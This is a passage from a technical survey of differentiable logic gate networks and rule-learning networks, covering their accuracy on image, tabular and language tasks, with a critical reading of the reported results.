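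The proposed remedy divides the trees into groups and adds a small circuit of gates that selects a group for each image by counting 1s, much as the group sum does. Since no group has to handle every image, the groups can specialise, and the average difference between trees rose to between 4.6 and 4.9 rows. Most of the repetition was in the lowest level of the trees, so the final version switches only those gates and shares the rest.

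On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 68.56% to 70.28%. A selector with untrained random gates reached 69.35%, so the learned choice accounts for about half of the small gain. Adding more layers still didn't help.

### From ten classes to 2,000

Nearly all these tests used ten classes. With more classes, a group sum that gives each one thousands of output gates looks wasteful. In *From MNIST to ImageNet*, Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested networks with up to 2,000 classes and found that results depended heavily on the temperature τ, by which the network divides each class's sum during training, and hardly at all on the number of output gates.

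Large groups need a high temperature, because their large leads would otherwise stop the learning early. With fewer gates per class, the temperature has to be lower, or the loss stays high however good the answers are. For example, the standard network in these tests has 64,000 output gates, so with 2,000 classes each class has only 32, and no lead can exceed 32. At τ = 100, even a perfect answer makes the right class only 1.4 times as likely as each of its 1,999 rivals, giving it a probability of 0.07%.

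The researchers confirmed this on a mixture of small grey images of handwritten characters and clothing:

| Classes | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| 11 | 91.3% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| 27 | 73.3% | 93.2% | 86.3% | 92.4% |
| 67 | 56.8% | 83.4% | 62.1% | 83.5% |

With a suitable temperature, the logic gate network performed about as well as the ordinary one throughout. A badly chosen temperature lowered its accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at 67 classes. Convolutional gate networks were even more sensitive to temperature. At τ = 10, one of them scored 88.3% with 67 classes but only 32.3% with two, where guessing would give about 50%.

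The test with 2,000 classes used artificial data. Each example had 784 bits. The class fixed the values of 5 to 40 of them, and the rest were random. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to about 50%, and a logic gate network with 256,000 gates per layer beat it. This shows that a group sum with 32 gates per class can separate thousands of classes, but the data suited gates unusually well because each class was defined as a list of bits with set values.

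The result was different on ImageNet-32, which contains real photographs from up to 1,000 classes, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The logic gate network came close to the ordinary one for up to 100 classes but fell behind with more, and doubling its width to 512,000 gates per layer made no significant difference. Brändle and colleagues point to the limit on each output gate's inputs as an explanation. With six layers, an output gate can depend on at most 64 of the 9,216 bits, or 0.7% of the picture, compared with 8% of each artificial example.

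### The distance from ordinary networks

On handwritten digits there is little left to gain. The best convolutional gate network of 2024 reached 99.35% on MNIST with 1.27 million gates.

On CIFAR-10, the 86.29% from the same year still appears to be the highest accuracy for a logic gate network. Networks with one-bit weights had already reached about 91%, though the most accurate of them needed the equivalent of 87 billion gates. The best ordinary networks have exceeded 99% for years, using much larger image collections. The studies of 2025 and 2026 used smaller networks on CIFAR-10, mostly scoring between 50% and 72%, so it is unclear whether their improvements would help a network with 61 million gates. Outside groups had difficulty checking this because the code for the convolutional version was still not public in 2025. Gerlach trained a network modelled on the 3-million-gate version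 and got about 71%, in line with the original report.

Results with more classes are much lower and less consistent. On CIFAR-100, the chains of An and colleagues reached 30.6%. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* lists 62.5%, less than eight points below its result for ten classes, which is a suspiciously small drop for a task with ten times as many. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images (64 × 64 pixels), the same method scored 13.4%. The paper states that logic gate networks are still less accurate than ordinary convolutional networks and transformers, and that scaling them to the size of large language models remains difficult.

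## What tabular data has required

A table gives a network far fewer inputs than a photograph does. Adult, the census dataset in Chen's comparison, describes each person in 14 columns, and logic gate networks were about as accurate on it as ordinary networks. But columns differ in ways that pixels don't, which is a problem for networks with preset thresholds and random wiring.

All pixels measure brightness on the same scale, so the same few thresholds suit all of them. In a medical table, one column may hold ages and the next an enzyme level, and each needs its own thresholds. If an enzyme level matters most around 40 units and the highest value in the data is 400, evenly spaced thresholds might lie at 100, 200 and 300, and the network can't distinguish a level of 30 from one of 90.

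Many columns are also irrelevant to the answer. Suppose a table is encoded as 50 bits, five of which matter. Only 10 of the 1,225 possible pairs of bits consist of two useful ones, so a gate with random inputs has a 0.8% chance of getting such a pair. A network with hundreds of thousands of gates will have many gates with two useful inputs, but a circuit small enough to read may have none.

The classes in tabular data are often very unequal in size. If 95 of 100 patients are healthy, a network that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time but useless for finding the sick patients. Many studies of tabular data therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the separate classes. This network's balanced accuracy is 50%, because it gets 100% of the healthy patients right and 0% of the sick ones.

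### Learned thresholds, gates and wiring

In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, Yue and Jha (2024) designed the differentiable logic network (DLN) to deal with the cut-offs and the irrelevant columns. Training can adjust every part of the network.

A DLN starts by rescaling each continuous column so that its values run from 0 to 1. Several threshold neurons then read the column, and each computes

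σ(s(x − b))

Here x is the value in the column, b is the threshold, s is the steepness and σ is the same sigmoid as in Chen's formula. With b = 0.4 and s = 2, a value of 0.6 gives an output of 0.60. If training raises s to 20, the output rises to 0.98, close to a definite "yes". After training, the neuron returns 1 if s(x − b) is positive and 0 if it is negative. It therefore tests whether the value is above the threshold when s is positive, and below it when s is negative.

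Each column gets four or six of these neurons. Their thresholds start at the cut-offs that a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) picks for that column, and training then moves them. Some thresholds drift below 0 or above 1, where no data lie, so their neurons always return the same value. This is useful because it removes questions that don't help. When Yue and Jha froze the thresholds at their starting values, the networks became larger and less accurate.

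Each gate learns which two inputs to use in much the same way as it learns its operation. For each input, it has one adjustable number per candidate in the previous layer, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. During training, the gate receives the average of the candidates' values, weighted by these probabilities. If three candidates have values of 1, 0 and 1 and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gate receives 0.8. After training, it keeps only the most probable candidate for each input.

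The DLN also learns its group sum. In the original logic gate network, each output gate belongs to exactly one class. In a DLN, each output gate has an adjustable connection to every class, and discretisation keeps only those with a strength of at least 0.8, so one gate can count towards several classes or none.

Gates and wiring are hard to learn together because each gate's inputs keep changing while its operation is being learned. Yue and Jha alternate between them. They fix the wiring at its most likely choices and train the thresholds and gates for some rounds, then fix those and train the wiring, including the connections to the classes. Training everything at once gave slightly less accurate circuits that needed slightly more operations.

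DLNs also reduce the number of options for each gate. A gate with 16 possible operations and 100 possible sources for each of its two inputs has 16 × 100 × 100 = 160,000 options. By default, a DLN allows eight operations and eight randomly drawn sources per input, which leaves 512. The eight operations are NOR, NAND, XOR, XNOR, OR, AND and the two that pass on an input unchanged. In principle, these operations are enough for any circuit, because NAND gates alone can build one. But they don't include implication, so "if A then B" can't appear as a single gate.

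Yue and Jha take two more measures to keep the training signal strong. They use the straight-through estimator, as in image networks. They also give the middle layers their own threshold neurons, which take input directly from the table, so information from a useful column doesn't have to pass through a long chain of gates.

Finally, the algebra program SymPy simplifies the trained circuit's formulas, removing gates that are redundant because a threshold neuron always gives the same output. Yue and Jha also tried pruning uncertain neurons during training, but it didn't improve accuracy. One of their finished circuits predicts heart failure from six of the 11 available columns, with a balanced accuracy of 70.5%.

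### Accuracy on small tables

Yue and Jha compared the DLN with seven other methods on 20 tables. They ranked the eight methods on each table and averaged the ranks, so the best possible average is 1. The rows below give balanced accuracy, in per cent, for five of the tables.

| Table | Training rows | Classes | Random forest | Ordinary network | Logic gate network | DLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
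| Heart failure | 224 | 2 | 68.6 | 59.7 | 62.6 | 68.4 |
| Stroke | 3,831 | 2 | 75.9 | 62.3 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| Mushroom | 5,898 | 2 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Human activity | 7,352 | 6 | 75.6 | 90.8 | 81.8 | 87.1 |
| Letter | 15,000 | 26 | 33.6 | 94.7 | 42.2 | 69.1 |
| Average rank, all 20 tables | | | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

The DLN had the best average rank, and its lead over the logic gate network is good evidence that learned wiring helps. Better starting thresholds can't explain the lead, because Yue and Jha gave the logic gate network thresholds from a decision tree, which worked much better for it than evenly spaced ones.

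The lead over the other methods is less certain. Many of the tables are tiny (the heart failure test had 75 patients, so one patient shifts the score by more than a point), and each score is an average of only four runs. The comparison also puts trees at a disadvantage. On Letter, where the task is recognising printed capital letters from 16 measurements, the decision tree used about six comparisons per answer. Six yes-or-no questions can separate at most 64 groups, which is very few for 26 letters in many fonts. Yue and Jha suggest that Letter may not suit rules, since trees also did badly on it, but larger trees might have done much better.

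Boosted trees are a harder test. XGBoost, the best-known program for building them, creates many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The 2024 comparison did not include XGBoost, but Yue and Jha (2025) did in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression*, which adapts the DLN to predict numbers such as house prices.

For this task, the votes become a weighted sum. Each output gate has a learned coefficient, so a rule might add $40,000 if the house is near the coast and has more than five rooms. Yue and Jha scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The table shows mean scores over 15 datasets and the typical number of basic gate operations a processor needs for one answer.

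| Method | Mean R² | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.614 | 12,700 |
| Decision tree | 0.777 | 1,550 |
| Ordinary network | 0.808 | 2,590,000 |
| DLN | 0.810 | 29,800 |
| Random forest | 0.815 | 175,000 |
| XGBoost | 0.852 | 625,000 |

The DLN matched the ordinary network using about 1% of the operations, but it did not beat XGBoost on any of the 15 datasets. It tied XGBoost on a dataset about the energy needs of buildings and came close on several others. On recordings of patients with Parkinson's disease, it scored 0.859, while XGBoost scored 0.975. Averaging two DLNs beat the random forest, but it meant there was a second circuit to read.

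On an ordinary processor, the DLN took 12.6 microseconds to process one row, the ordinary network 39.8 and XGBoost 227. Part of that lead comes from software, because Yue and Jha wrote a program to turn the DLN into compiled code but ran the other two with their standard libraries. When the models processed 32 rows at a time, the ordinary network came much closer, taking 1.62 microseconds per row against the DLN's 1.11.

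In the regression study, removing the middle layers' direct access to the table lowered the mean R² from 0.802 to 0.782 in a smaller search, and from 0.798 to 0.649 on the Parkinson's data. Lowering the temperature during training, which gradually sharpens all the blends into definite choices, helped almost as much. The alternating phases were unnecessary here, since training everything at once did slightly better (0.802 against 0.799).

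### Learning from an ordinary network

DLNs still perform worse than ordinary networks on some tabular datasets, and making them larger doesn't reliably help. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha tried to close the gap with distillation, in which a trained network (the teacher) helps train another (the student).

A label in the data says only "sick" or "healthy". A teacher gives probabilities, which also tell the student which cases are close. Trained networks tend to be overconfident, so distillation softens the probabilities by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a temperature T before the softmax. With raw scores of 4 and 0, for example, the teacher is 98% sure of its answer. At T = 4 the scores become 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The student then minimises

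αT² × (distance from the teacher's softened probabilities) + (1 − α) × (error on the true labels)

where α sets how much the teacher counts and T² makes up for the smaller slopes that softening causes. Suh and Jha expected this to suit DLNs because the group sum, where the corrections start their way back through the layers, gets little information from a bare label. The finished circuit doesn't need the teacher.

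The experiments compared four versions on the same 20 tables. The first searched for α, T and network size together. The second kept the size fixed and tried 25 combinations of α and T. The third used the teacher only while training the gates, and the fourth used it only while training the wiring.

| Table | Teacher | DLN alone | Best distilled DLN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 79.3 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
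| Cirrhosis | 58.8 | 45.6 | 54.0 |
| Heart disease | 83.8 | 79.7 | 86.6 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 83.7 | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| Letter | 97.0 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| Stroke | 94.9 | 77.3 | 75.4 |

The largest gain was 15.6 points, on liver disease. On Stroke, all four versions made the DLN worse. On heart disease, the student outperformed its teacher, so the softened outputs may help by stabilizing training as well as by transferring the teacher's knowledge.

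These gains are probably overstated. The last column shows the best of four versions, chosen by test score, and no version was best on every dataset. Of the 80 distilled results, 41 were better than the plain DLN, 34 were worse and five were equal. Some of the starting scores were also low. On cirrhosis, the 2024 DLNs had already averaged 54.0, the same as the best distilled one, and on liver disease they had averaged 66.5.

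The teachers' scores are also doubtful. On Stroke, the ordinary networks of 2024 had a balanced accuracy of 62.3, and a rise to 94.9 is hard to explain by better training. The jump on Pancreatic cancer is similar, from 58.4 to 83.7. The teachers' figures may be plain accuracies, which would overstate their performance on tables with unequal classes. In that case, the students are closer to their teachers on those tables than they appear. The gap on Letter looks real, because the earlier study found one of about the same size.

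Distillation can also save time. On Adult, finding good settings for a DLN and then training it took about 13 hours and gave an accuracy of 82.64%. Suh and Jha then skipped the search, picked a fairly large network arbitrarily and distilled it from a teacher that was 85.50% accurate. This took about three hours and gave 82.60%. They ran each procedure once and don't report how the same large network does without a teacher, so some of the saving may come from skipping the search. Even three hours is long for a table of this size, since the teacher took about five minutes.

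### Networks that learn AND/OR rules

A DLN is compact, but its gates still form layers and its answer is a vote, as the hepatitis C example showed. Other designs restrict the network's structure more, so that the trained network is already a list of rules.

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses one layer of AND neurons followed by an OR neuron for each class. Each AND neuron is a rule, and a class applies if any of its rules does. Every condition in a rule has a weight between −1 and 1. A weight of 1 means the rule requires the condition, −1 means it requires the opposite, and 0 means it ignores the condition. A condition with truth value x and positive weight w contributes the factor 1 − w(1 − x), and one with weight −w contributes 1 − wx. The neuron multiplies these factors, which makes it a weighted version of the product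 AND.

Suppose a rule gives "the jacket is green" a weight of 0.8 and "the figure holds a sword" a weight of −0.65. A figure with a green jacket and a sword gets 1 × 0.35 = 0.35, which is hard to put into words. After discretisation, the weights are 1 and −1, the same figure gets 0, and the rule becomes "the jacket is green and there is no sword". Each rule also keeps a number that estimates how often the class applies when all the conditions hold, since the table may lack some relevant facts.

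Rules that contribute nothing soon stop learning, so the program gives them new random weights after every pass through the data. To discretise the weights, the program goes through them one by one, tries 0 and the whole number with the same sign as the weight, and keeps whichever gives the lower loss on the training data. This is more careful than rounding every weight to the nearest whole number, but slower.

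Perreault and colleagues compared their design with the Rule-based Representation Learner, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (2021). The older design also learns AND and OR neurons but passes their outputs to a linear classifier, so each rule adds to or subtracts from a score instead of determining the answer by itself. The table gives F1 scores, with the average number of rules in brackets.

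| Table | Rows | Neural Logic Network | Rule-based Representation Learner | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 958 | 100 (8) | 100 (314) | 99.9 |
| Chess endgame | 3,196 | 99.3 (9) | 99.5 (462) | 99.3 |
| MONK-2 | 432 | 79.2 (19) | 95.3 (101) | 87.9 |
| Kidney disease | 400 | 98.1 (7) | 98.9 (35) | 99.0 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 65.4 (69) | 80.3 (2,855) | 70.5 |

In tic-tac-toe, the task is to tell from the final board whether X has won. The Neural Logic Network found exactly the eight rules a person would write, one for each row, column and diagonal. The older design was just as accurate but needed about 40 times as many rules, because it spreads the answer over many small contributions. The exact solution to MONK-2 takes 15 rules. The Neural Logic Network found about half of them, while the older design found none but scored much higher.

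On the Adult dataset, where no short list of rules exists, the Neural Logic Network used 69 rules averaging more than 22 conditions each and still scored five points below XGBoost. The older design's ten-point lead over XGBoost is surprising, and the scores may not be comparable, because F1 can be calculated for one class or averaged over both.

Readable rules can expose a problem that a perfect score would hide in an opaque network. On the kidney data, Perreault and colleagues merged five trained networks and found four rules that classify all 400 patients correctly. One rule is "if the patient has diabetes, the patient has chronic kidney disease". Anyone with medical knowledge can see that this describes the 400 people in the table and not patients in general. Perreault and colleagues warn against treating the rules as exact. They also simplified the merged network on the same 400 patients,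 so its perfect score is not a test on new ones.

Rules of this kind are not unique either. In an early trial on tic-tac-toe, the network replaced the two diagonal rules with "if a diagonal contains no O, X has won". This rule is equally correct for the finished boards in the data, but another user with the same table would get a different explanation.

Łukasiewicz networks are meant to compute exact logical connectives. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Carlos Leandro tested three ways of pushing every weight to −1, 0 or 1 during training, so that the neurons become AND or OR gates with optional negations. On MONK-3, one run reached 97.2% accuracy after six steps, with a formula that amounts to "the body is not octagonal and the jacket is not blue".

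That formula is only half of the true rule. The other half accepts figures with a green jacket and a sword, so the formula wrongly rejects those with an octagonal body. These make up 12 of the 432 possible figures, or 2.8%, which is exactly the error. The missing half of the rule therefore accounts for all of the error, though Leandro attributes it to wrong labels in the data. The run was also lucky, as the average over ten runs was 71.4%.

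Clean weights did not ensure accuracy on other datasets. All three methods reached only about 67% on Mushroom, which DLNs classify perfectly. Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five measurements and was right for 85% of 61 test patients. However, the summary of results lists an accuracy of 60.0% in all ten runs for the training method that produced the formula, and the two figures can't both be right if they describe the same runs.

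### How large the tables have been

All these tables are small compared with image datasets. The column counts for the DLNs and the Łukasiewicz networks include a separate column for every category, such as each possible jacket colour.

| Study | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and Jha, classification | 203 to 15,000 for training | 10 to 67 |
| Yue and Jha, regression | 231 to 15,324 for training | 4 to 37 |
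| *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* | 122 to 9,898 for training | 17 to 111 |
| Perreault and colleagues | 178 in total to 125,973 for training | 4 to about 40 |

Suh and Jha used the 20 classification tables and added Adult, whose full version has 48,842 rows. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023), a later version of 2021 work by Wang and colleagues, reports better results than other readable models on ten small and four large datasets.

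The table with 125,973 rows records network connections, and the task is to tell normal connections from attacks. Perreault and colleagues' network learned 24 rules and reached an F1 of 99.7 on the training data. On the test data, which include 16 kinds of attack absent from training, its F1 fell to 81.4. An older method that searches for rules by mathematical optimisation needed 37 rules and did worse in training (95.9) but better on the test (84.8).

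These networks are slow on large tables because each row takes a lot of computation. They handle rows separately, so a table with ten times as many rows takes only about ten times as long per pass, whereas the time to evaluate an LTN's axiom about pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. For Neural Logic Networks, much of the computation comes from discretisation. The network for Adult has 46,913 adjustable numbers, and testing each of them once on 32,561 rows takes about 1.5 billion evaluations. A million rows would take 47 billion. For DLNs, the computation comes from searching over gates and wiring, for which standard deep-learning software has no fast routines.

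The competing models in these tests are also fairly old. The standard paper on XGBoost dates from 2016, and none of the studies from 2024 to 2026 compares its logic networks with newer tabular models pretrained on many other tables.

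## What natural language has required

A threshold can turn a measurement, such as an enzyme level, into a truth value, but words have no numerical scale on which to set a threshold. A system that applies logic to text therefore needs another component to convert the words into numbers or bits. In most systems so far, an ordinary neural network has done much of this conversion, and it has been far larger than the logic component that uses its output.

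Chen wrote in August 2025 that integrative models had not been applied to natural-language data, which was nearly right. IBM had used LNNs on text since 2021, but the LNNs took as input only scores that other programs computed from the words. The first recurrent logic gate network, which learned to translate sentences, appeared in the same month as Chen's paper. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* lists the later extensions of logic gate networks, and the recurrent network is the only one that deals with language, while the others cover images, regression and time series.

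### Weighted rules for linking names

Entity linking means matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database. In a question about who composed the soundtrack of "Cameron's Titanic", "Titanic" could be the ship or the 1997 film. The ship's entry is called "Titanic", so it gets a spelling similarity of 1.0, against 0.4 for the film. But the film's entry links to James Cameron, and slightly more entries link to the film than to the ship.

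Jiang, Gurajada and colleagues (2021), in *LNN-EL*, used an LNN to weigh such clues. A lookup service supplies up to 100 candidates for each name, and other programs then score every candidate:

| Score | What it measures | What computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Name (four versions) | Similarity between the name and the entry's title | Three spelling formulas and a set of word vectors |
| Context | Whether the entry's description mentions the other names in the text | A spelling formula |
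| Type | Whether the entry is the right kind of thing, such as a person or a film | BERT, a language model from 2018 |
| Prominence | How many other entries link to this one | A count |

The LNN never receives the words themselves. It combines the scores through three rules, and a candidate is a match if any of them holds:

- Name rule: at least one name score is above its threshold, and the entry is prominent.
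- Context rule: the same, and the context score is above its threshold.
- Type rule: the same as the name rule, and the type score is above its threshold.

Training adjusts the thresholds and the weights of the conditions, and the system picks the candidate with the highest truth value.

Adding the context rule raised the F1 score on one data set from 75.9 to 88.0. In classical logic, the rule would add nothing if it shared its thresholds with the name rule, because every candidate that satisfied it would also satisfy the name rule. "A or (A and B)" is equivalent to A for the same reason. The context rule helps because the truth values are graded and weighted, so a good context score can rank one candidate above another.

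The thresholds are also softer than they look. A hard threshold has no slope, so the system multiplies each score f by σ(f − θ), where θ is the threshold and σ the sigmoid. Since f and θ both lie between 0 and 1, this factor stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.19 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.31. Someone who reads "the score is above 0.5" would expect a candidate scoring 0.4 to fail the condition, but it only gets a lower value.

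Jiang and colleagues tested the system on three question datasets, with 4,000, 408 and 2,974 training questions. The table gives F1 scores. BLINK is an entity linker based on BERT and trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Method | LC-QuAD | QALD-9 | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with hand-set weights and thresholds | 80.0 | 78.2 | 75.5 |
| Product connectives, learned thresholds | 86.6 | 83.1 | 82.6 |
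| Logistic regression on the same scores | 86.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| LNN | 87.6 | 88.5 | 85.1 |
| BLINK alone | 87.0 | 89.1 | 92.1 |
| Logistic regression with BLINK's score added | 90.4 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| LNN with a rule for BLINK's score added | 90.2 | 91.0 | 92.3 |

Logistic regression adds up weighted scores, so comparing the LNN with it shows how much the logic contributes. The LNN scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher without BLINK, but its lead disappeared on LC-QuAD when BLINK was added. The LNN reached 92.3 on WebQSP only with BLINK, which accounted for most of that score.

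The largest version of the LNN had only 72 adjustable numbers. Finding the candidates and computing their scores took 20 to 33 seconds per question, while the LNN took about a hundredth of a second. The LNN's small size made it easy to inspect. When adding one score made the results on WebQSP slightly worse, the researchers could trace this to a low weight on the group of conditions that contained the score.

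IBM's question-answering system NSQA, also from 2021, divides the work in a similar way. A trained parser turns the question into a graph of its meaning, and other trained components match its words to database entries and relations. The system then converts the graph into a logical query for an LNN to reason about. If the parser misparses the question, the LNN reasons correctly about the wrong query. Language models with external solvers have the same weakness.

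### A few gates on top of a language model

*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) applies this idea to features from inside a large language model instead of hand-picked scores. It uses small circuits to monitor Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, while the model processes text. Such monitors can check for misuse, for example.

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token. A person can rarely interpret a single number on its own. Another network, called a sparse autoencoder, turns each list into about 16,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can describe, such as a topic, though some have no clear meaning.

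Spanioli and David turn each feature into three bits: whether it was active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. They keep the bits whose frequency differs most between "yes" and "no" examples, and then build a circuit in three ways:

- Compiling: train a logistic regression, round its weights, convert it into gates with chip-design software, and prune the gates that matter least.
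- Searching: try out many logical formulas and favour short ones that fit the data.
- Training: train a logic gate network by gradient descent, with every gate starting as a wire.

The most accurate small circuit came from searching on 12 of the 24 tasks, from compiling on 8 and from gradient descent on only 4. With so few inputs, a program can search the formulas directly, so gradient descent loses its main advantage. It is also still limited by fixed wiring and a discretisation step.

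The chosen circuits used 3.8 features and 3.5 gates on average. Their mean accuracy was 80.49%, compared with 81.66% for a classifier that used all 16,000 features. The circuits had one advantage, because they could use bits from every layer and token, while the classifier had only the last token at layer 20. When Spanioli and David gave five-gate circuits the same information as the classifier, the circuits scored 7.64 points lower.

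A person can read a circuit of three or four gates completely, which is rare among learned circuits for text. Reading these circuits also exposed shortcuts in the data sets that would have stayed hidden in a large classifier. But the circuit explains only the last step of the decision. Whether a feature is active depends on billions of weights, and the feature's name comes from a separate database of descriptions that may be wrong.

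### Translating sentences with gates

*Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* trained a network of logic gates directly on text to translate English into German. One part of the network processes the English sentence word by word and passes a layer of bits from each step to the next, so the bits after the last word represent the whole sentence. Another part uses those bits to produce the German sentence one word at a time.

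Words enter the network through an embedding, a table with 1,024 adjustable numbers for each of 16,000 English and German words. During training, a sigmoid squeezes these numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and an extra term in the loss pushes them towards 0 or 1. After training, rounding turns each word into a fixed string of 1,024 bits. The finished network is a table of bits followed by gates, with no ordinary neural network in front. Nobody assigned meanings to the bits, though, so a reader would have to work out what each one represents before making sense of the first gate.

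The embedding has 16.4 million numbers, while the whole network has 1.53 million gates. About 84% of those gates are in the last three layers, which select the next German word. The network scores each word by group sum, adding the outputs of the 30 gates assigned to it, so a vocabulary of 16,000 words requires 480,000 output gates. In short trials, accuracy was 23.3% with 30 output gates per word and 17.6% with 16. At 30 gates per token, Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would require 7.7 million output gates.

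The researchers trained the network on WMT'14, a standard collection of 4.5 million sentence pairs, and compared it with three small ordinary networks. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy is the share of words predicted correctly.

| Network | Size without the embedding | BLEU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with two layers | 11.9 million weights | 5.98 | 35.3% |
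| GRU | 4.9 million weights | 5.41 | 34.2% |
| Gate network before discretisation | 24.4 million numbers | 5.00 | 30.9% |
| Simple recurrent network | 4.4 million weights | 4.59 | 29.6% |
| Gate network after discretisation | 1.53 million gates | 4.39 | 27.7% |

A GRU is a recurrent network with extra controls on what it keeps from earlier words. The gate network nearly matched it during training, but discretisation lowered the gate network's BLEU score by 12%. The finished circuit did worse than even the simple recurrent network. These scores are all very low. The original Transformer scored 28.4 on the WMT'14 English–German benchmark in 2017, with far more training and no comparable limit on sentence length.

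Sequences here were limited to 16 tokens. In short trials with 64 tokens, average accuracy fell to 7.6%, with a standard deviation of 13.1 points. If there were three runs, as in most of the paper's trials, those figures fit two runs that failed almost completely and one that reached about 23%, roughly the accuracy with 16 tokens. Longer sequences may therefore make training unreliable but not impossible. The paper lists vanishing gradients on long sequences as a limitation, although the measured gradients were above zero in every layer at the end of training.

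Splitting words into smaller pieces reduced accuracy from 23.3% to 11.1%. This is a serious limitation because current language models rely on such pieces to handle rare words, names and misspellings that are missing from any fixed list of whole words.

The gate network was much better than the ordinary networks at remembering earlier words. In one test, each network had to repeat the word from 12 positions earlier. The gate network was right 64.6% of the time, the GRU 28.1% and the simple recurrent network 2.1%. One likely reason is that the gate network has a larger memory. Its decoder passes on 48,000 bits at each step, while the ordinary networks pass on 256 numbers.

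### Gates inside a Transformer

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, whose central operation is attention. For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It multiplies one token's query by the keys of the other tokens to get scores, then averages the values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. In "Sam fed the cow because it was hungry", attention can pass information from "cow" to "it".

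Attention is hard to convert into logic because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the text. When one factor is a fixed weight, a table can store the product for every possible value of the other. A table for every combination of query and key would be impossibly large, because each is a long list of numbers.

*Predicate Neuron* avoids the problem by leaving attention unchanged. Its neuron has a single adjustable number, θ, that makes it an AND below 0.25, an OR from 0.25 to 0.75, and an XOR above 0.75. OR is in the middle because its truth table is closer to each of the others than they are to one another.

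The researchers put these neurons into a small Transformer that predicts the next word of Wikipedia articles. Ordinary layers produce numbers between 0 and 1, the logic neurons combine them in pairs, and another ordinary layer processes the results. The model then multiplies that layer's output by the output of an earlier layer, so the logic strengthens or weakens signals that ordinary arithmetic computes. The embedding, the attention and the final choice of word are also ordinary arithmetic. The model has 2,917,776 adjustable numbers, and its layer sizes imply that only 128 of them select a logical operation.

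| Model | Loss | Right word among the top five | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With logic neurons | 3.819 ± 0.034 | 53.4% | 3,134 s |
| Without | 3.869 ± 0.089 | 52.6% | 2,479 s |

A loss of 3.82 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 46 equally likely words. Without the logic neurons, the number is 48. This improvement is smaller than the variation between runs of the ordinary model, and training with the logic neurons took 26% longer.

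The comparison also does not show that logic caused the gain. The version with logic neurons has the extra multiplication and about 83,000 extra parameters, nearly all of them in ordinary layers. A fair test would keep all of that and replace only the logic neurons with ordinary ones. The researchers ran a test of this kind on a simple function with jumps, where the ordinary version reached a similar error but learned more slowly. They did not report one for the Transformer, and they left it to future work to measure how well people can understand these models.

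Shi, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Gate-Level Boolean Evolutionary Geometric Attention Neural Networks*, proposed replacing standard attention with a version in which queries and keys are strings of bits. XNOR compares each pair of bits and returns 1 when they are equal, and the score is the number of 1s. For example, 1011 and 1001 agree in three of four places, so their score is 3. To account for distance, the network flips some of the bits for tokens an odd number of steps away. Training uses relaxed gates, as in other logic gate networks.

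This design handles images, and each pixel attends only to its neighbours. The paper analyses the design theoretically and discusses possible uses but includes no test results, so it is still unknown whether gradient descent can train such attention well, let alone on text.

### Turning a trained network into tables and rules

Researchers can train an ordinary network first and then convert it to logic, instead of training logic on text. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, from November 2026, does this for a whole Transformer, including its attention. This partly answers Chen's objection that gate networks lose a language model's knowledge, because the circuit starts from a network already trained on a large amount of text.

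The main example is DistilGPT2, a language model from 2019 with 82 million parameters, which the researchers had trained further to sort tweets into four emotions. It has six blocks, each consisting of attention followed by ordinary layers. The circuit that replaces it works as follows:

1. A table gives each token one of 64 states and one of 256 word codes. Words share a code if they affect the network's attention and its answers in similar ways.
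2. Each block has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel. For each head, small tables reduce the query to one of 16 codes and the key to two codes, one for the token's state and one for its word code, with 16 possible values each. Two tables of 16 × 16 whole numbers then give the scores for every combination, and another table adjusts for distance.
3. The circuit selects every token whose score is within 3 points of the highest.
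4. For each head, it records simple facts about the selected tokens, such as "at least one has word code 17" or "at least two are in state 5".
5. Rules use these facts to give each token a new state, which goes to the next block. A rule is an OR of ANDs, and each AND has at most six conditions.
6. After the last block, every true fact about the final token adds a fixed number of votes to each emotion. The emotion with the most votes is the answer.

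Grouping the queries and keys makes attention small enough to fit in tables, but it also discards a lot of information. DistilGPT2 passes 768 numbers per token from one block to the next, while the circuit passes one of 64 states and keeps the word code unchanged.

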